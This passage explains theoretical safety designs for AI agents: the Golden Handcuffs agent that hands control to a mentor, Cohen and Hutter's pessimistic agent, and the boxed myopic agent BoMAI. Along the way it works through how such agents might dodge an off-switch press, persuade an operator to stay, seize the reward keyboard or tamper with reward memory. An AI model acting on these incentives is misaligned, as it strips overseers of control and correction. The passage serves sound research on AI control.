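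Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them without the dangers of exploring alone. At step t, one of these explorations starts with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, an exploration has a 1% chance of starting at step one million and would last about 23 steps. Explorations then take up at most 35% of the first million steps and 0.7% of the first trillion.

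### Stopping complexity

The safety proof uses stopping complexity to measure how novel a situation is. The stopping complexity of a history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history bit by bit and halts exactly at its end, without any input marking where that end is. If the robot has just pulled a red lever for the first time, the stopping complexity is low, because "halt at the first pull of the red lever" is a short program. A history that ends in the middle of an ordinary shift usually requires a longer program.

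The stopping probability, a related quantity, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of the history. If the shortest program that does this has 30 bits, the stopping probability is at least 2^−30.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove (Theorem 5) that for some constant C, the agent hands over control whenever the stopping probability is at least C/(L + 1). While in control, the optimising policy also never takes an action that would raise the stopping probability to that level.

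The proof builds pessimistic environments out of ordinary ones. It combines any program that predicts the agent's percepts with a second program that reads the history. The combination gives the same percepts as the first program until the second program halts, after which the reward is −L forever. The universal prior contains all these combinations. If the second program is only now halting, the combination has so far made the same predictions as its ordinary counterpart, so the evidence can't favour the counterpart over it. The agent therefore assigns a probability of at least c × (stopping probability) to receiving −L from now on, where the fixed constant c accounts for the instructions that combine the two programs.

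Call this probability p. Without the disaster, value can't exceed 1, so the best plan is worth at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p.

The value is −1 or less once p reaches 2/(L + 1), so the mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to a history with one more action added, so an action that completes a simple new event also has a value of −1 or less. The optimising policy acts only if some action has a value of more than −1, and it chooses the action with the highest value.

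### No simple event without a precedent

Corollary 6 applies this to events such as pulling a lever or cutting a cable. A program must be able to recognise the event from the history, and the event's complexity K is the length of the shortest program that does so. The instruction "halt the first time this happens" adds only a fixed number of bits. So if L is at least 2^(K + C), for another constant C, the optimising policy never causes the event before a mentor has done so.

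If the stopping probability after the first pull of the red lever is 2^−30, and we ignore the constants, pulling the lever is worth at most 1 − (L + 1)/2^30, which reaches −1 when L is about 2^31. Guarding against an event with a complexity of 30 therefore takes an L of about 2^30, or roughly a billion, ignoring the factor of two.

The same L covers every event up to that complexity, so the designers don't have to list the events they fear. With a still larger L, an event must already have happened more than once before the optimising policy can cause it. For L = 2^40 and an event of complexity 30, it must have happened at least 37 times, again ignoring constants.

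### How often does the mentor take over?

If the mentor had to take over forever, the agent would be no more useful than the mentor. Theorem 3 excludes this. If the true environment has prior weight w, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger fires is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

The reason is that the agent keeps predicting a disaster that never happens. Each time it gives some probability to a negative reward at the next step and gets an ordinary one, environments without such rewards gain weight. Over the agent's lifetime, these mistaken probabilities total at most ln(1/w) on average, which is about 13.9 for w = 2^−20. When L is 100, an immediate disaster needs roughly a 1% chance to bring the value down to −1, and the agent can assign that chance about 1,390 times. The agent also gives probability to disasters at later steps, which multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − γ),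 or 10, to about 14,000 steps.

With L = 2^30, the limit rises to about 1.5 × 10^11 steps. At one step per second, that is 4,700 years instead of four hours. The true numbers may be much lower than these upper limits, but Corollary 6 also implies a lower limit, though Ebtekar and Cohen don't draw this conclusion. "The robot has taken another step" is a very simple event that happens for the nth time at step n, so the mentor must make every decision until n × (log₂ n)² is roughly as large as L.

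Their performance result, Theorem 1, compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step, it takes the reward the best mentor could expect by taking over for good, subtracts the agent's own expected reward, and squares the difference if it is positive. The expected sum of these squares over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T, so the average shortfall goes to zero. Theorists call the total shortfall regret. (The comparison covers only mentors that the agent selects for exploration with at least some fixed probability.)

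This bound is also weak when L is large. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed T, and the bound is informative only once it falls below T. The following figures come from applying the theorems with γ = 0.9, w = 2^−20 and a single mentor. The second and third columns ignore unknown constants.

| L | Complexity guarded against | First steps all left to the mentor | Upper limit on safety handovers (average) | Steps until the performance bound is informative |
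|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 9 | 14,000 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 2^20 | 20 | 6,500 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^41 |
| 2^30 | 30 | 2.4 million | 1.5 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^59 |

The constants could make this much worse. If they added up to 20 bits, guarding against an event of complexity 30 would take L = 2^50, and the limit on handovers would rise by another factor of a million. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether designers can tune the trade-off well enough for real tasks.

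The Golden Handcuffs agent's handovers are better timed than the interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, because the agent leaves its first decisions to a mentor.

### What does this do for an off switch?

A mentor who takes control can do anything the agent could do, and Ebtekar and Cohen mention shutting the agent down as one option. The optimising policy can't resist while the mentor is in control because it isn't selecting the actions. It also has no direct reason to prevent handovers in advance, because it plans as if it will never hand over control.

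The theorem protects the switch itself better than safe interruptibility does. In the earlier warehouse example, the robot saves a step by driving through the receiver in the doorway. A safely interruptible robot must eventually do this, but a Golden Handcuffs robot with a large enough L drives around the receiver for as long as its mentors do, because breaking it would be a new event.

But a program has to recognise the event from the agent's actions and percepts. If the robot can't see whether the receiver is broken, the program must model enough of the warehouse to infer this. Every ten extra bits in the program multiply the required L, and therefore the limit on handovers, by 1,024.

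The agent's own estimate, rather than an operator's button, triggers the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to make the handover more robust, since it doesn't depend on a signal that the agent might respond to by playing dead. But an operator may see a danger that the agent doesn't, and the theorems include no way for the operator to call in the mentor.

The first button press can set off the trigger by itself if it appears in the agent's percepts, because "the button has just gone down" is a simple new event. No source discusses this case, but it follows from Theorem 5. An awkward consequence is that an agent following the optimising policy has a reason to avoid a first press, because it expects a value of −1 or less to follow.

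Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step with γ = 0.9, and the operators will press the button at the next step with probability q and otherwise never press it. The agent can keep working, or it can spend a step on a familiar detour that keeps it out of their reach. Working is worth at most 0.5 − 1.35q and the detour is worth 0.45, so the agent takes the detour once q is above about 4%. An agent that valued the press at 0, as AIXI values a permanent shutdown, would take the detour only if q were above 11%.

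The operators could make button presses familiar to the agent by practising them while a mentor is in control. The agent would then have less reason to avoid them, but after enough presses the theorem would no longer guarantee a handover.

A better solution is probably an ordinary override that gives control to a mentor whenever the operators want. Theorems 3 and 5 would still hold, because neither depends on who selects the actions at other times. The performance result would need a new proof. If the override does not appear in the agent's percepts, the agent has no new event to be pessimistic about, although it may still learn to recognise an operator walking towards the button.

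### Limits of the mechanism

The agent is uncomputable, like AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that large neural networks could approximate it, but they have not built such a system.

The mechanism also treats harmless and harmful novelty alike. If no mentor has ever stacked boxes six high, the robot won't do it first, even if it would be safe and save a lot of space. The same applies to any simply described achievement beyond the abilities of all the mentors, so the mechanism can block the superhuman performance for which someone might want the agent. More adventurous mentors would help, if somebody can establish that they are safe.

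The guarantee depends on how the mentors behave. If a mentor breaks the receiver once, that sets a precedent, and the guarantee no longer covers breaking it. Mentors must also handle any situation the optimising policy leaves them in, which may be one they would never have got into themselves.

Corollary 6 gives only some protection against a successor without the handcuffs. Building one for the first time may be an event that takes few bits to describe. But if the mentors regularly write software, a dangerous program differs from the many harmless ones before it only in its details, and describing those may take far more bits than L can cover.

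### Planning for the worst case

The idea of avoiding unprecedented events goes back to Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent ranks its candidate environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across these environments is highest, without using an imaginary loss.

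Suppose three environments have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A new route is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in them, and the usual route is worth 0.5 in all three. An agent with β = 0.8 considers only the first two environments, so it takes the new route, whose worst value is 0.8. With β = 0.95 it considers all three and keeps to the usual route. The new route has the higher Bayesian average, at 0.78.

The agent also decides at each step whether to ask its mentor. It samples one environment and one model of the mentor's behaviour according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve there. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the two values are 0.7 and 0.5 and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.1. It always asks if its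 worst-case value is 0.

For each event, the safety proof uses one pessimistic copy of the true environment, which is identical until the event happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Before the event happens, the agent can't tell the two apart from experience, so their relative weights stay fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the copy is always among the environments the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

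The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the copy's weight relative to it. With w = 2^−20 and c = 2^−30, a guarantee of 99% requires β to be within about 9 × 10^−18 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which can raise the weight of the true environment. If it rose to ½, β could be about 500,000 times further from 1.

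This covers disabling an off switch for the first time. Cohen and Hutter prove in general that, with the same high probability, no unprecedented event of the kind they consider helps the agent get more reward. This is stronger than showing that the agent does not resist one particular signal, but again it protects only a switch that the mentor leaves alone, and the agent hands over control on its own judgement.

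To motivate their design, Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without proving it, that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing the keyboard on which operators type its reward. If the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, it expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because in the worse case the operators would be dissatisfied.

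A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. In general, the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero.

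The 2020 agent's guarantee leaves a small chance that it will cause the event, while the Golden Handcuffs agent's guarantee leaves none if L is large enough. The Golden Handcuffs agent also has a bound on how fast it learns, although the table shows that this bound can be weak. The 2020 agent, however, works with restricted classes of environments, such as those that a program can simulate within a given time. A computer could therefore at least approximate it, though the calculation would take far too long for any large class.

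### An agent in a sealed room

Both agents still care about rewards in the distant future, which gives them a reason to resist permanent shutdown. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) remove that reason with an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types in replies and rewards. It acts in episodes of a fixed number of steps and maximises only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0. BoMAI's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before anything it has said can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing by acquiring power there.

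The same reasoning applies to shutdown, though Cohen and colleagues don't work it out. If someone switches the computer off between episodes, BoMAI loses nothing that it values, so it has no reason to try to prevent this. During an episode, however, it isn't indifferent to being stopped. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a reward of 0.5 each, and the operator wants to leave after step 40. BoMAI would lose 30 units of reward if the door opened, so it would try to persuade the operator to stay. The room and a time limit on each episode restrict what it can do.

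BoMAI also has a human mentor, separate from the operator, who takes over for whole episodes. The more BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over an episode. Because BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn under its prior, these episodes become rare, and in the limit it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. The mentor is there to teach BoMAI and plays no part in the safety argument.

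That argument has a weak point. BoMAI might model its reward as the number in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all of its experience. Under the first, it could try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the memory.

Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the prior. They multiply an environment's weight by a factor below 1 for each unit of memory it uses during an episode. With a factor of 0.1, a hypothesis that needs 20 more units than the true environment starts with 10^20 times less weight. They assume that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis needs more memory than the true environment if outside events affect the current rewards in it, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Under this assumption, they prove that BoMAI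 eventually uses only harmless hypotheses, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe.

The evidence for the assumption is modest. Among better-than-median agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also covers only the limit. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about BoMAI's behaviour before then, so the designers have to rely on the room to contain it in the meantime.
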